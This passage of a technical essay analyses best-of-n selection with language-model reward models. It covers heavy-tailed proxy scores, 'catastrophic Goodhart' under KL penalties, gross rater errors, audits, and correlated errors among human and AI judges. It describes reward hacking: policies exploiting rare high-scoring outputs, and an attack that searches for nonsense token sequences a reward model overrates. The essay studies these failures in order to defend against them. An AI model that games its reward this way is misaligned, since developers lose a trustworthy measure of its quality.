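Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, to train the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses. Training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the proxy score exceeds x with probability x^(−3). One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A model that produced such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by at least 10 with a KL of only 0.15. Responses that score above 100,000 are far rarer, but the model would need to produce them only 0.01% of the time for the same increase, and the KL would be about 0.002. By using ever rarer, higher-scoring responses, a model can reach any average score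 with almost no KL while nearly all its responses stay the same. Kwa's team call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Best-of-n can't concentrate on rare responses in this way, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19, slightly higher than the model's in the example, but it returns a one-in-a-billion response at most two times in a billion.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound how much best-of-n can raise the average proxy score. They assume that the chance of a score beyond x is at most 2 × exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails, 1 to exponential tails, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Under this assumption, the average proxy score rises by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe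 failure possible under a KL penalty.

The bound limits only the proxy score, so it is consistent with the finding that heavy-tailed errors return the winner to average quality. A winner with a moderate score can still be an average response. The bound also does not cover power-law tails such as Student's t, for which the largest of n errors grows as n^(1/α). With α = 3, going from 10 candidates to 10,000 makes the largest error about ten times larger. If errors are independent of quality, both best-of-n and a KL-penalized model can therefore end up no better than the original model. But best-of-n reaches that point gradually as n rises, so the developer can stop earlier.

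An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why a heavy-tailed score is not in itself a problem for best-of-n. They raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign, and used the result to train a language model. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. That score was much more stable under a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in a response's likelihood more heavily. The transformation would not affect best-of-n, because it preserves the order of the scores.

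### How heavy real tails are

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for sequences of random tokens were also approximately normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. The best sequence the team found when searching for high Starling scores scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But it was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

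These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. They provide little evidence about faults rarer than about one in 16,000.

Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also attacked a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, by training a small language model to find token sequences that the reward model would score highly, even if the sequences made no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal. Skywork's scores kept rising, while those of a separate reward model rose and then fell.

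So how heavy the tail is depends on how the responses were found. Best-of-n draws ordinary samples, so the light-tailed measurements are more relevant at moderate n. They are less reassuring if someone can write responses designed to fool the score, as when a company ranks documents that outsiders submit.

### What a small rate of gross errors does

Even when nearly all errors are normal, rare gross errors can limit n. Suppose each candidate independently has a chance d of a gross error that puts it at the top, whatever its quality. If no candidate has one, selection works as usual. If any does, the winner is in effect a random response and the gain is zero. Hence

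gain = (1 − d)^n × r × s × a_n.

For the running example, with s = 1, c = 4 and one label per candidate, the gains are:

| n | No gross errors | d = 0.5% | d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The best n is about 23 when d is 1% and about 38 when d is 0.5%. This n doesn't depend on r, so reducing ordinary noise raises the gain but doesn't make a larger pool safe. Lowering d from 1% to 0.5% raises the maximum gain from 0.68 to 0.79, the same improvement as buying about 46% more labels to reduce ordinary noise.

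If gross errors occur mostly on bad responses, the limit is tighter. When the responses with gross errors are on average one standard deviation worse than the rest and d is 1%, the best n falls to 12, and picking from 64 candidates gains only 0.08.

### Averages and medians

Averaging reduces ordinary noise well but is a poor defence against extreme errors. Let a single label's error exceed x with probability C × x^(−α), where C is a constant. The average of k labels exceeds x when their errors add up to more than k × x, and for large x this nearly always means that one of them exceeds k × x by itself. Any of the k labels could be that one, so the probability is about

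k × C × (k × x)^(−α) = k^(1−α) × C × x^(−α).

Averaging therefore multiplies the tail by k^(1−α) and leaves its index unchanged. When α is below 1, it makes extreme errors more common.

The median of k labels, with k odd, exceeds x only if at least (k + 1)/2 of them do. If the errors are independent, the probability of this at large x is roughly proportional to the single-label probability raised to the power (k + 1)/2, so the tail index rises from α to α × (k + 1)/2.

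With α = 3 and five labels, averaging makes extreme errors 25 times rarer but leaves the tail index at 3, while taking the median raises it to 9. If 1% of single labels have an error above x, about 0.04% of averages do, compared with 0.001% of medians. Doubling x makes such an error eight times rarer for the average and about 500 times rarer for the median.

When errors are normal, the median is less precise than the average. With five labels, its error variance is 43% higher, so it takes a median of about seven labels to match an average of five. The median is also a bad choice for yes-or-no labels, which have no extreme errors to guard against. It becomes a majority vote with only two possible values, which leaves many candidates tied.

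Gross errors make the choice between average and median more important. Suppose there are 16 candidates and 1% of labels contain a gross error, large enough to put a candidate at the top even after averaging with four normal labels. In the running example, the approximate gains are:

| Labels and rule | Labels bought | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One per candidate | 16 | 0.67 |
| One per candidate, with the winner rechecked | about 17 | 0.79 |
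| Five per candidate, averaged | 80 | 0.59 |
| Five per candidate, median | 80 | 1.20 |
| Five per candidate, average of the middle three | 80 | 1.25 |

Buying five times as many labels and averaging them makes the result worse, because each extra label is another chance of a gross error. Without gross errors, averaging the same number of labels would gain 1.32. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five labels and averaging the other three recovers most of that gain.

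Rechecking is the cheapest improvement in the table. A gross error matters only if the affected candidate wins, so it is enough to buy a fresh label for the winner and, if the two labels are wildly different, reject it and check the next candidate. This takes 1 + n × d checks per prompt on average, or 1.16 here.

A developer can also reject implausibly high scores without buying any labels. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that any of 16 candidates scores more than five standard deviations above average is about 1 in 200,000, so discarding such scores would almost never lose a good response. Discarding them would be a mistake where quality itself is heavy-tailed, because the few outstanding responses would be lost.

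All these remedies need a second rating whose errors are independent of the first's. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the second rating has to come from a person or a different model. Even that fails if every rater makes the same gross error.

### Using an audit to limit n

A reward model that serves a million prompts would need over a million labels to recheck every winner. An audit of a sample of responses, which the developer pays for once, is much cheaper. If m randomly chosen responses contain no gross errors, d is probably below 3/m (with 95% confidence). To keep the chance that a gross error decides a prompt below 5%, n × 3/m must be at most 0.05, so

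m = 60 × n.

That is 960 clean responses for n = 16 and 3,840 for n = 64. At $0.50 per check, the larger audit costs $1,920, which is small compared with the cost of 100,000 training labels. If the audit finds gross errors, the developer can estimate d and limit n accordingly.

The audit could instead compare the true quality of winners at two values of n, which also detects faults that don't look like gross errors. This takes more labels because each measurement is noisy. With c = 4 and d = 1%, reliably detecting the fall from 0.67 at n = 16 to 0.55 at n = 64 would take about 2,700 prompts, with two labels each.

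Audits will often find nothing to fix. In 130 tests, two for each pair of task and reward model, the rule that Gui and colleagues used to limit n clearly helped only nine times. Eight of those nine were on programming tasks, so it makes sense to audit each kind of task separately.

An audit cannot justify an n larger than the number of responses audited. Suppose one response in 100,000 has a gross error. An audit of 3,840 responses has a 96% chance of missing it. At n = 64 the error hardly matters, because only 0.06% of winners would have it, but at n = 100,000 about 63% would. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size, a fault can be rare enough to have almost no effect within the pool and still return the winner to average quality at some larger n. Halving the share of responses with the fault doubles the range of n over which it stays hidden.

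HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true quality to find the best n. Differentiating V(n), the earlier integral for the winner's expected quality, with respect to n gives

rate of change of expected quality = average over winners of R × (1/n + log u).

Here u is again the winner's score quantile. Log u averages −1/n among winners, so the rate is zero when their quality is uncorrelated with log u. HedgeTune searches for that point, and can tune soft best-of-n the same way by adjusting how strongly the choice favours high scores.

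Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point as n changes, which would mean the search cannot stop at the wrong one. The theorem holds if quality turns at most once as the score rises, but not in general. In the earlier example, the top 1% of mathematics answers by score are wrong. If the top 0.01% were right again, the chance of a right answer would peak at n = 6, fall to about 5% near n = 460, then climb above 99% by n = 50,000. Such patterns are probably rare, and only a very large audit would reveal the second rise.

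Measuring true quality is expensive, so a method that needs only the scores would be attractive. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes one that adjusts the selection rule for each prompt. It estimates the shape of the upper tail with the Hill estimator, which is based on the average logarithm of how far the most extreme values exceed a cutoff. Depending on the shape, the method either behaves like best-of-n or moves towards a cautious rule that weights responses in proportion to their scores. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

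Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, assume that the share of responses within a distance x of the maximum is about x^(1/κ), and call the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 4, about 32% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, so high scores are common, whereas in the usual heavy tail a few extreme scores lie far from the rest.

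The scores alone also cannot distinguish extreme quality from extreme error. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores did not help predict where a limit on n would improve results, while measures that used true quality predicted it well. They could not test Best-of-Tails because their scores lacked the fixed maximum it requires. The Hill estimate is also imprecise for a single prompt, with a standard error of about 35% when it is based on the eight most extreme scores. Best-of-Tails may still be useful where true quality is unavailable, but a few thousand checked responses are better evidence for deciding how large n can safely be.

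## When raters share their errors

Averaging several labels helps only if the raters make different mistakes. If five people all overrate a confident answer, their average rating will also be too high. So far we have mostly assumed that errors are independent, which makes repeat labels look more valuable than they are and implies that enough labels can reach any level of accuracy.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

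Let t be the error variance of one label, which is c × s², and let rho be the correlation between two raters' errors on the same response. The variance of the sum of k errors consists of k variances of t and k × (k − 1) covariances of rho × t. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

t × (rho + (1 − rho)/k).

If rho is positive, we can think of each error as a shared part with variance rho × t plus an individual part with variance (1 − rho) × t. Averaging over more raters shrinks the individual part but not the shared part.

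Independent raters would have an average error variance of t divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of raters:

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1) × rho).

When the errors of any two raters have correlation rho, a group of raters is never equivalent to more than 1/rho independent ones. With rho = 0.25, two raters are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, four to 2.3, eight to 2.9, and a thousand to slightly less than four.

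The formula comes from survey statistics. Leslie Kish used it in *Survey Sampling* (1965) to describe how much precision a survey loses by interviewing several people from the same cluster, such as a neighbourhood. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied similar reasoning to expert advice in 1985. They showed that dependence between sources limits the precision and value of their combined information, however many sources a decision maker consults.

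By the same formula, matching m independent raters takes m × (1 − rho)/(1 − m × rho) correlated ones. With rho = 0.25, matching three independent raters takes nine correlated ones, and matching the equivalent of three and a half takes 21. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same variance formula for judgements that compare language models. In data from Chatbot Arena, it found almost no loss of precision from correlated judgements, because the same prompt rarely comes up twice. Shared errors matter much more when several raters judge the same response.

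### Errors that cancel

An error that raters share affects selection only if it varies among the responses to a prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates this kind of error from a judge's offset for a prompt, which is the same for every response and so cancels in selection, as before. For example, if every rater adds two points to the longest answer, that may change which answer is picked.

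The correlation rho should include only the part of raters' errors that varies among responses to the same prompt. To measure it, a developer should first subtract each rater's average error for that prompt. Otherwise, raters who are all generous on poetry and harsh on mathematics would seem to have highly correlated errors, even though these shared biases don't affect which response is picked.

### Splitting 64 labels again

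With independent errors and c = 4, the best way to spend 64 labels was to put four on each of 16 candidates, which gave a gain of 1.25. The next table shows the same calculation with shared errors.

| Labels per candidate (k) | Candidates (n) | Effective raters, rho = 0.25 | Gain, rho = 0.25 | Gain, rho = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.6 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.3 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
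| 8 | 8 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

At rho = 0.25, the best number of labels per candidate falls from four to two, and at rho = 0.5 it falls to one. A developer who doesn't know about the shared errors and still buys four labels per candidate loses only 4% of the best gain at rho = 0.25. Most of the loss comes from the shared errors themselves, which lower the best possible gain from 1.25 to 1.11.

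There is a simple way to find the best split for any rho. From the raters' point of view, a response's quality and its shared error are one quantity, with variance s² × (1 + c × rho). The individual errors are noise around it, so the apparent noise ratio is

c' = c × (1 − rho)/(1 + c × rho).

With shared errors, the gain is what independent raters with noise ratio c' would give, divided by sqrt(1 + c × rho). The divisor doesn't depend on how the budget is split, so the best split is the same as for those independent raters. In the example, c' is 1.5. At a budget of 64 labels, labelling each candidate twice increases the gain only if c' is above about 0.8, which for c = 4 requires rho below about 0.45.

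Increasing the budget also helps less when raters share their errors. With independent errors, each fourfold increase adds about 0.43 to the gain. With rho = 0.25, it adds about 0.30, so the gain rises from 1.41 with 256 labels to 1.71 with 1,024.

Shared errors strengthen the case for single labels in reward-model training too. The earlier rule sets the best number of labels per item by the ratio of label variance to item variance, and a shared error counts towards item variance because repeat labels don't remove it. If a specialist writes each prompt for $2, a label costs $0.50, and label variance is four times item variance, four labels per item are best when no error is shared. If a quarter of that label variance is shared, two or three are best.

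### What an outside rater is worth

With very many raters, only the shared error is left. It acts like the systematic bias described earlier, with variance rho × t, so accuracy cannot exceed

r = 1/sqrt(1 + c × rho).

In the running example, this ceiling is 0.845 for rho = 0.1, 0.707 for rho = 0.25 and 0.577 for rho = 0.5. Four raters from four unrelated pools, giving one label each, reach 0.707, the same as an unlimited number of raters from one pool with rho = 0.25.

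A rater from an independent pool can therefore be worth a large premium. Define the precision of a score as s² divided by its error variance. If two scores have independent errors, the precision of their best weighted average is the sum of their precisions. An outside label adds 1/c, however many labels the candidate already has. A further label from the original pool adds only

(1 − rho)/(c × (1 + (k − 1) × rho) × (1 + k × rho)).

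Dividing the first by the second gives how many times as much precision the outside label adds as another label from the pool. With rho = 0.25, the ratio is 1.7 after one label from the pool, 2.5 after two, 4.7 after four and 11 after eight.

Suppose 16 candidates have four labels each, with c = 4 and rho = 0.25. A fifth label from the same pool raises the gain by 0.03, from 1.06 to 1.09, while an outside label raises it by 0.12. The developer would have to buy ten more labels per candidate from the original pool to match the outside label. Even a much less accurate outsider, with a noise ratio of 18, raises the gain slightly more than a fifth rater from the pool with a noise ratio of 4, provided the outsider's errors are independent and the average gives the noisier label less weight.

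### How much AI judges have in common

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of shared errors among AI judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

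The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

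Kohli repeated the test with preference pairs instead, using 1,000 from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The average error correlation was 0.440, and the effective number of judges was 1.99. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

The 0.440 figure is not quite rho, because it is the correlation between whether one judge is wrong on a pair and whether another is. Every judge makes more mistakes on close pairs, so these correlations are positive even if the underlying errors are independent. In the additive model, judges who are each wrong on 9% of random pairs would have a correlation of 0.23 with no shared errors. A correlation of 0.44 at that error rate corresponds to a rho of about 0.47. RewardBench pairs also differ more clearly in quality than samples from one good model, and some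 of the judges are now quite old. A rho between 0.4 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a mixed panel of AI judges, but a developer should measure it on the actual task.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. On the main test, errors were only 0.047 more correlated within a company than between companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies was worth only 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Kohli also tried more complex ways of combining the votes, some of which used the correct answers to set the weights. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

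Repeated runs of a single model are usually worth even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models with different prompts. On one benchmark, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even at the top of that range, 20 ratings would have been worth only 1.89.

These results overturn the earlier advice to the public agency, which was to buy nearly 60 AI labels per candidate instead of six human ones. The agency has 20 candidates and $200 at stake per standard deviation of quality. With c = 5.3 and rho = 0.47 for the AI judges, 60 AI labels are only as informative as about two with independent errors, and their accuracy is 0.53. Six human labels with c = 4 and independent errors reach 0.77. After label costs, the six human labels are worth $229, and the best number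 of AI labels is worth $192. A mixture of ten AI labels and four human labels per candidate is worth about $242 after costs, if human and AI errors are independent of each other. The agency should therefore buy a mixture, even though an AI label costs a fiftieth as much as a human one.

Some shared errors are easy to remove. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour whichever response came first, although their instructions warned against it. Adding a tenth judge would not fix this, but judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the preference if it is constant.

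### Averages of several reward models

Developers also average the scores of an ensemble of reward models, in the hope that if one model overrates a response, the others will not. Afrin and Shihab summarize the two best-known studies. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that cautious rules, such as using the lowest score in the ensemble, could substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when the labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that were pretrained separately made better ensembles than ones that differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more diverse ensembles had errors that every member shared, and picking the highest-scoring response could still exploit them.

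Afrin and Shihab bound how much damage such faults can do. Let v be the error variance of the ensemble's average score, and suppose the errors have tails no heavier than normal ones. The winner of n candidates then overstates its own quality by at most

sqrt(2 × v × log n)

on average, apart from any constant offset. Its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. The second bound follows from how the winner is chosen. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, so any shortfall in quality is no larger than the difference between the two candidates' errors. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest. Adding reward models lowers v only as far as rho × t, so the bounds stop shrinking too.

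The argument holds even if errors depend on quality and candidates depend on one another. This generality makes the bound very loose. With four raters per candidate, 16 candidates, c = 4 and rho = 0.25, the upper bound on the average shortfall is 6.2 standard deviations of quality, whereas the Gaussian model gives an average shortfall of 0.70.

Afrin and Shihab tested how much real reward models share their errors by scoring responses from two small language models with up to four reward models, built on three different base models. A separate reward model stood in for true quality. The four reward models were equivalent to 1.56 independent ones on the first language model's responses and 1.49 on the second's. With 32 candidates, using four reward models instead of one reduced how much the winner's score overstated its quality by 33% and 46% respectively, but reduced the quality gap between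 the winner and the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of using more reward models from the effect of which ones were used.

The effective number of 1.5 is probably too low, because one reward model stands in for true quality. Any error in its score for a response appears as the opposite error in every other model's score, which inflates the measured correlation between their errors. An effective number of 1.5 corresponds to a measured correlation of about 0.55. If the stand-in's error variance were as large as the others', the true correlation would be only 0.1, and four reward models would be worth about three independent ones.

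A second test avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. The team had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 questions and compared every possible ensemble. Averaging the scores of all five picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model did on average (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.8). About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so even the ensemble chose wrongly on most of the questions it could have got right. Other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest and several kinds of weighting, did about as well as a plain average. The language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the benefit could be quite different with a stronger model.

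### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors cannot be estimated from the labels alone without further assumptions. Suppose h is any quantity that varies among the responses, such as a bonus for length. For any set of raters, adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with every statistic calculated from them. No one can therefore tell from the scores whether the raters are right to value length or all share a bias towards it.

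Agreement between raters can make their labels look more accurate than they are. In the running example, where c = 4 and rho = 0.25, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.4, and the raters agree on 63.1% of random pairs. A developer who assumed independent errors would conclude that c is 1.5 and that one label has an accuracy of 0.63, when its accuracy is really 0.45. The developer would still divide the budget correctly, because the best split depends on the apparent noise ratio, which is 1.5. But they would expect a gain of 1.56 from two labels on each of 32 candidates and get 1.11.

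Agreement does give an upper limit on rho. In the additive model, the correlation between two raters' scores is

(1 + c × rho)/(1 + c),

which is never less than rho. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.2, then rho is at most 0.2. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ceiling on accuracy depends on c × rho. A noise ratio of 12 with rho = 0.1 limits r to 0.67.

Disagreement among raters is no better at revealing shared errors. The average spread of scores within a panel depends only on the errors the raters don't share, so it is equally small whether they are all right or all make the same mistake. This may help explain why choosing training pairs by disagreement has shown so little benefit. Afrin and Shihab tried it in three small training runs, and the improvement over random selection was too uncertain to show whether it helped.

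The remedy is an outside measurement of quality, which the paper calls an anchor. A single imperfect anchor isn't enough, because its error looks like an error that all the raters share. In a simulation where the average's true error variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor became noisier. With two anchors, the developer measures each response's error against both and calculates the covariance of the two measurements. The anchors' errors don't contribute to this covariance if they are independent of each other and of the raters' errors. In the simulation, the two-anchor estimate stayed at 0.62.

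A formal guarantee needs many measurements. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error variance using 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, with scores between 0 and 1. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the safety margin was 0.61, so the guarantee was useless. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. If people had to provide both anchors at $0.50 a judgement, that would cost about $200,000.

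A rough estimate takes far fewer. Suppose two outside raters have errors independent of each other's and of the pool's. In the additive model, the squared accuracy of a rater from the pool is

r² = (correlation with the first outsider × correlation with the second)/(correlation between the two outsiders).

Suppose all three correlations are 0.2, while the correlation between two raters from the pool is 0.4. Then r² is 0.2, so c is 4, and the extra correlation within the pool implies that rho is 0.25. With correlations this low, the estimate needs a few thousand responses.

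Finding suitable anchors may be harder than paying for them. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab considered had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measurements of the same quality with independent errors should correlate positively, so at least one model was not a usable anchor for open-ended prompts. Where the task allows it, running the code or checking the answer is a much safer anchor.

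### What we know about human raters

No one seems to have measured rho for the people who label preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* acknowledges this and suggests one reason rho might be substantial. Many raters work for the same contractors, on the same schedules and with the same distressing material, so fatigue or stress could push their preferences in the same direction. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the raters would be equivalent to only 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only illustrative, though, and most of the evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation. The paper also notes that a consistent shift biases the labels even if raters are independent. If 20% of labels come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a soothing response, the overall preference shifts by three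 percentage points, regardless of the dataset's size.

Kohli's data are indirect evidence that people share fewer errors than AI judges do. Ten human labels per item, drawn from the hundred available, had an effective number of independent labels between 4.0 and 5.8, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. But the majority of the same hundred people defined the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The correlation therefore does not measure errors that nearly everyone shares.

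Groups of raters with different backgrounds might share different errors. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset on which two experts agreed with each other and so did two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Random error could produce the same figure, so it doesn't establish that each group shares errors. If every rater independently chose the better response 81.5% of the time, two unanimous pairs would contradict each other on about 9.3% of items.

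Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority four to seven percentage points more often than with the experts'. This may be because the AI models learned from crowdworkers' preferences, though the paper didn't test that explanation. If so, crowdworkers would not be a fully independent check on an AI judge, and experts would be worth a higher premium.

Other recent work measures a separate problem, how people use rating scales. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate offset and slope to one reward model's scores to match each of 1,394 people's ratings. This reduced the error in predicting those ratings by 8.6%, but the share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.34% because an increasing rescaling of one score doesn't change its order. Slopes matter when a developer averages several people's ratings, since someone who uses the whole scale has more influence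 than someone who stays near the middle. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Dividing each rater's scores by the standard deviation of those scores before averaging gives everyone a similar influence.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between three people's ratings of emotional text from eight systems. These are correlations between scores, so they don't show how correlated the raters' errors are. In the additive model, a score correlation of 0.17 is consistent with either independent errors and c of about 5, or errors correlated at a rho of 0.1 and c of about 12. The raters also consistently favoured different systems. Adding raters would average out those personal preferences, but adding items would not.

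Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Averaging would cancel out this inconsistency if it were random, but inconsistent raters may also err in the same direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

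The paper measured a bias in one direction, not a correlation between errors on competing responses. Part of that bias could be a general leniency that would cancel in best-of-n selection. The paper also found that small changes in wording could drastically change a person's rating. If a phrase in the instructions affects all raters in the same way, it produces a shared error. Rewording the task for half of the raters would be a cheap way to detect it.

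### When a shared error is a shared preference

One could argue that if nearly all raters prefer longer answers, then longer answers are better and there is no error to correct. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly defines the correct verdict on a pair as the share of a population that would prefer each response. Under that definition, asking enough randomly chosen people removes nearly all the error, so there is no ceiling on accuracy.

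The objection is correct when the raters are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. A company that wants its customers to like a chatbot's tone can treat such raters' shared preferences as quality. The objection is less convincing when the raters all come from one contractor, because their shared preferences may be peculiar to that workforce. It fails when quality depends on facts, because an answer with a wrong dosage is dangerous even if every rater finds it convincing.

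Afrin and Shihab prove that the labels cannot show which view is right, so the developer has to decide what the score should measure. The developer can also compromise and count only part of what raters share beyond quality as error. In the running example, that shared part has variance 1. Accuracy cannot exceed 0.707 if all of it is error, but the limit rises to 0.866 if half of it is genuine preference.

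One way to check for a shared error is to show raters what they may have missed. If they still prefer a longer answer after learning that its extra paragraphs repeat the first, that is good evidence of a real preference. If they change their minds, the original labels contained a shared error, and more labels collected the same way would have repeated it.

### Gross errors that everyone makes

The median protects against gross errors because it is badly wrong only when most raters make one on the same response. If every rater believes a fabricated citation, or a bug attaches the wrong text to a response before anyone sees it, the median is as wrong as the average.

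Suppose again that 16 candidates have five labels each and ordinary errors are independent with c = 4. When 1% of labels contained an independent gross error, averaging gained 0.59 and the median gained 1.20. If the same gross error instead affects all five labels on 1% of candidates, averaging gains 1.12 and the median gains 1.03. Averaging does better than before because each candidate has one chance of a gross error instead of five. The median can't remove an error that all five labels share, and it is still less precise on ordinary errors. Adding raters from the same pool would not reduce the 1% of candidates affected.

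The average correlation between raters' errors gives little information about the risk that they are all wrong at once. According to Afrin and Shihab, Josef Chen proved in 2026 that pairwise correlations don't determine how often this happens in a group of models. For example, nine judges might each be wrong on 10% of items, with an error correlation of 0.44 between any two. If most of their errors come from items that fool everyone, all nine are wrong on 4.7% of items. If instead a fifth of the items are so hard that each judge independently guesses, all nine are wrong on only 0.04%, even though the error rate and correlation are the same.

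Rechecking the winner still works only if the new rater doesn't share the fault. It then restores nearly all of the 1.32 that averaging would gain if there were no gross errors. The new rater needs to check something beyond the text, for example by running the program or opening the cited source, because another reader of the same text may be fooled in the same way.
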